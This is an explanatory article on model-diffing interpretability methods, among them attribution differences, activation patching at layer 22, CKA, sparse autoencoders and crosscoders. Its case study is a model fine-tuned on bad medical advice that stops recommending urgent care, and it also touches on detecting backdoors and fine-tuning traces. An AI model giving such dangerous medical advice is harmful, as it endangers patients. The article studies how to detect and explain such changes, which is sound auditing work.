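The researchers used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero embeddings, combined the scores over the response tokens, and subtracted the reference model's scores from the updated model's. On their example prompt, "headache" had the highest score in the updated model. Its score had risen from the reference model, but the score for "mild" had risen more. Someone looking only at the updated model would have wrongly picked "headache" as the word with the largest gain. "Mild" had the largest gain in all three training runs, which used different random seeds.

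This is a neat illustration, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports the token result for only one prompt. With three seeds, the result is unlikely to come from the randomness of one training run, but it may not hold for other prompts. The paper also reports no attributions for the placebo model, so "mild" might gain influence after any fine-tuning on medical text, including good advice.

It's also unclear which response the scores were computed for. The proposed framework calls for the same target response under both models, but the description of the experiment refers only to "each generated response token". If each model's scores were computed for its own response, part of the gain for "mild" could come from the updated model having written different advice.

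Ciaperoni and colleagues themselves call these score differences "primarily correlational".

### What the patching showed

The researchers chose a layer to patch by comparing the two models' states with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of prompts. The early layers matched closely, but the last three differed, and layer 22 differed most. The pattern was almost the same for paraphrased prompts and other training seeds, with correlations of 0.99.

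They then replaced the updated model's state at layer 22 with the reference model's at every step as it answered the 93 urgent prompts. The urgent-care rate rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, an increase of 11.8 points (95% interval 2.2 to 20.4). This is 11 of the 17 recommendations that the fine-tuning had removed. A language model that rated safety from 1 to 5 gave the patched responses 3.73, compared with 1.97 without the patch and 3.57 for the reference model.

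The researchers also patched in the other direction. Each patch roughly amounts to joining one model's first 22 layers to the other's last two, so the four results fit in a single table:

| | Reference model's last two layers | Updated model's last two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's first 22 layers | 29.0% | 22.6% |
| Updated model's first 22 layers | 10.8% | 10.8% |

The updated model's first 22 layers are enough to produce the whole fall in the rate, even when followed by the reference model's last two layers. The updated last two layers lower the rate by about 6 points when they receive the reference model's states, but not at all when they receive the updated model's. *Same Targets, Different Computation* uses this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, to test whether a late change works without the earlier ones. With 93 prompts, a gap of 6 points could easily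 be due to chance.

Patching layer 3 instead of layer 22 brought no recovery, with a rate of 7.5%, so the changes that matter are probably somewhere between layers 4 and 22, which is most of the network. The state at layer 22 carries the results of all earlier layers, so a successful patch there doesn't mean that layer 22 itself made the difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws the same distinction and copies weights between models to look for a signal's source, because patching activations shows only where the signal flows once the model has produced it.

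When the researchers patched the placebo model, its rate fell from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the reference model's 29.0%, though the fall wasn't significant. So the patch doesn't simply push every model towards urgent advice. But copying in the reference model's states should pull any model towards the reference model's behaviour, so we can't infer anything more specific about the harmful training from this result.

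Finding the right layer was harder in the larger models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, CKA was lowest at the last layer, where a patch would trivially reproduce the reference model's output. The researchers therefore rescaled the states so that a few very large dimensions couldn't dominate. Similarity was then lowest at layer 13 of 32 in Llama, and they patched there. In Qwen3-4B it was lowest at layer 15, but patching there produced several broken responses, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B it was still lowest at the last layer, so they used the third-to-last. Patching moved all three models' responses towards the reference model's, but the researchers chose the layer by similarity alone only in Llama.

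Patching established something that the attribution couldn't, because it changed an internal state and measured the effect on the behaviour itself, over 93 prompts and with controls. But the patching result doesn't concern the word "mild", and no experiment in the paper shows that the difference at layer 22 caused the increased influence of "mild".

### Is comparing explanations enough?

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that each kind of comparison is incomplete. Similarity measures can find differences that have no effect on behaviour. Comparisons of internal features may pick up changes that the training step under study didn't cause. Patching gives causal evidence, but an auditor may struggle to interpret it. They therefore propose ten requirements for explaining a change in behaviour, including matched measurements, placebo models and causal tests. Their experiment uses existing tools,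 so the proposal is more about standards of evidence than a new method.

The researchers answer three objections, one of which is that testing the model's behaviour is enough. They reply that tests can find a problem but can't predict the next one or show how to fix it. The experiment supports the claim about fixing problems, at least as an illustration. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the two models' responses using states from layer 22. While the updated model was writing, they subtracted the direction the classifier had learned. In their example, this made the advice safer without retraining. The experiment doesn't support the claim about prediction, because no explanation in it predicted a failure that tests had missed.

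The paper's best evidence that explaining the updated model alone is not enough comes from a *sparse autoencoder*. This network rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few features, which people can then try to label. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight became less active. None of the eight was among the updated model's 20 most active features, so studying that model alone would have missed what training suppressed.

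The feature labels only partly fit the bad advice, though. Features for acute injuries and for confusion became less active and one for diet and long-term risk became more active, but so did a feature for poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies.

Ciaperoni and colleagues answer the last objection, that existing comparisons are sufficient, by arguing that comparisons without shared standards can give plausible results that contradict each other. In one experiment that illustrates this problem, they added the clause "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts and measured how much it raised the urgent-care rate in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The placebo model in this experiment had trained on creative writing.

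| Model | Rate without the clause | Effect of the clause, 95% interval in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 46.2% | 2.2 to 17.2 |
| Updated | 2.2% | −4.3 to 5.4 |
| Placebo | 48.4% | −4.3 to 12.9 |

Only the reference model responded significantly to the clause. The effects in the updated and placebo models differed by 3.2 points, well within chance. Without the placebo, an analyst would conclude that the bad medical advice had made the model insensitive to the clause.

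Even the claim that the updated model lost sensitivity is doubtful, because its rate was so low. The clause raised it from 2.2% to 3.2%, a difference of one prompt. In log-odds, that is an increase of about 0.4, the same as going from 46% to roughly 56%, which would be well inside the reference model's interval. The updated model might therefore respond to the clause as much as before, from a much lower starting point. In the earlier example, this would correspond to a change in the threshold but not in how the symptoms are read.

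### Other kinds of internal evidence

Four other methods compare models from the inside, and most of them describe a difference without testing what it does.

| Method | What it locates | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Connections between blocks that affect the output | It estimates the effect of removing a connection but doesn't remove it |
| Layer similarity | Layers that arrange the same inputs differently | No |
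| Activation differences | A direction that separates the models' states, often related to the training data | Only if the analyst adds or removes the direction and reruns the model |
| Crosscoders | Concepts that only one of the models seems to represent | Only with the same kind of follow-up |

#### Connections before and after reinforcement learning

Every block in a transformer reads the sum of all the earlier blocks' outputs, so we can think of each pair of blocks as a connection. Removing connections one at a time would take a run for each. *Edge attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one forward and one backward pass:

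rise in loss without the connection ≈ −(gradient of the loss at the receiving block's input) · (sending block's output)

Apart from its sign, this is gradient times input applied to internal connections instead of prompt tokens, so it has the same problem with saturation.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) applied this to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved. Three pairs consist of a model before and after PPO or GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that train a model on responses it has just written. The fourth is a model before and after DPO. The table shows the change in the average absolute connection score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the longest stretch of text they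 could analyse.

| Model | Training | Change in average connection score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +13% |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +15% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% |

After PPO and GRPO, the scores were usually also more varied and less concentrated in a few very strong connections. Exceptions included DeepSeek-Math on college mathematics, where the average score fell for three of the four text lengths. After DPO, the scores were also less concentrated, but neither their average nor their variety rose consistently.

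Zhang and colleagues think the difference arises because PPO and GRPO let the model explore its own responses, while DPO learns from a much more static set of preference pairs. That's plausible, but only one of the model pairs used DPO, and no other pair starts from the same model. The difference could just as well come from Qwen2.5 or its training data. Each model's attributions were also computed on its own responses, so some of the change may come from differences in the text.

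The researchers tried to test the causal link by training a smaller model at two sampling temperatures. The connection scores rose more at 0.6 than at 1.0, and accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2% at 0.6 but stalled at about 36.5% at 1.0. But temperature affects everything the model learns from, so it could have changed the connections and the accuracy separately. A direct test would be to weaken the connections that had grown stronger and check whether accuracy fell.

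#### Similar layers

Layer similarity is even less direct evidence about mechanism. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* uses a layer's activations at the last token to find each text's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 2,048 texts. Two layers are similar if most of these neighbours are the same in both. This measure showed the late-layer differences between the two versions of Gemma-2-9B.

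However, models trained separately can also look alike. For one text, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B and a layer of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten neighbours, though different companies trained the models. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that two models compute their answers in the same way. A small change could also greatly affect behaviour without changing many neighbours.

#### A trace on unrelated text

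Subtracting the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's can reveal the subject of the training data, even when both models are processing unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences at the middle layer over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They translated this average into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's states to see what the model would write. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the related words included "stocks" and "investments".

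They gave this information to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the information did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Some of the 33 models were versions trained on bad medical advice, from the same earlier project as the setting used by Ciaperoni and colleagues.

Minder and colleagues also tested the effect of this average difference on three models trained on false facts. They replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's state that lay along the difference with the corresponding part of the reference model's state. The models then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. Doing the same with differences between random positions had almost no effect. They conclude that the average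 difference is a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject.

A constant lean can affect attributions like the constant t in the earlier example. If bad-advice training pushed every state in the same direction, "mild" and many other words might gain influence as a side effect. Narrow fine-tuning may also be an unusually easy case, since broad chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind, and mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data greatly reduced the trace.

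#### Shared dictionaries of features

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for both models. It joins the two models' states for the same input into one vector and learns to rebuild that vector from a few features (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). Each feature has one direction in the reference model and another in the updated model. If a feature's direction in the reference model has length zero, the feature appears to be new.

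A shift in attribution may not reveal a changed mechanism. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains how a concept that both models have can appear in only one. Suppose the reference model represents mild pain with two features, "mild" and "pain", and the crosscoder gives the updated model a single feature for "mild pain". Only the description has changed, although the new feature seems to be something that training created. Both descriptions can score equally well on the crosscoder's training objective.

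Newer crosscoders are designed to make real differences between models easier to find. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve a set of features for each model and another for what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves space for features that aren't shared, and uses the difference between the models' states to guide what those features learn. It found features related to the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested, while older versions found them in four to six. A feature counted only if adding it to the model's states produced the behaviour, so these results include a causal check. However, they only cover narrow fine-tuning, where the difference is easiest to find.

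A feature that people can interpret may also have little effect. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) used patching to try to transfer a fine-tuned model's accuracy gain to the original model. Copying the fine-tuned model's position within one interpretable plane raised the original model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying its position along a small set of directions in which the two models differed most raised accuracy to 73.0%.

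### Linking a word to a mechanism

To connect an attribution shift with an internal change, an analyst can patch the updated model and then measure the word's influence again. Here are invented results for two patches in the medical example:

| | "I have chest pain" | "I have mild chest pain" | Effect of "mild" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Updated model | 2 | 0 | −2 |
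| Updated model with patch X | 3.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Updated model with patch Y | 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Patch X restores more of the score for mild chest pain, but it raises both scores equally and leaves the effect of "mild" unchanged. Patch Y removes 1.2 points of the 1.5-point shift, so it contains most of what changed the model's response to the word. The layer 22 patch that recovered 11.8 points could be of either kind. Running it on the urgent prompts with and without words like "mild" would show whether it changes the effect of those words or raises all scores equally.

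The patch should be as small as possible. Copying the reference model's entire state at a late layer nearly turns the updated model into the reference model, so the effect of "mild" would return to its old value whatever the mechanism. A patch limited to one attention head, one token's position or a few directions is more informative. The reverse patch, from the updated model into the reference model, should then make the reference model respond more strongly to "mild".

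Small patches have risks too. *Same Targets, Different Computation* warns that patching can mislead when it creates states the model would never normally produce or opens pathways that are usually inactive. The broken responses from Qwen3-4B may come from such unnatural states. Patches of the same size along differences between unrelated states, like those Minder and colleagues used, would show how much disruption to expect from any patch.

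The analyst should also remove the average difference between the two models on unrelated text, then score the prompt again. If the shift for "mild" disappears along with the shifts for many other words, the model probably acquired a general tendency rather than a new way of processing "mild".

Ciaperoni and colleagues didn't examine checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, so we don't know whether "mild" gained influence before, during or after the fall in urgent advice. If the gain came only afterwards, it can't have caused the fall.

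Another test is to remove the training examples that use words like "mild" to play down symptoms, add other bad advice in their place, and train the model again. If the new model still fails to recommend urgent care but no longer shows the shift for "mild", the shift wasn't necessary for the harmful behaviour.
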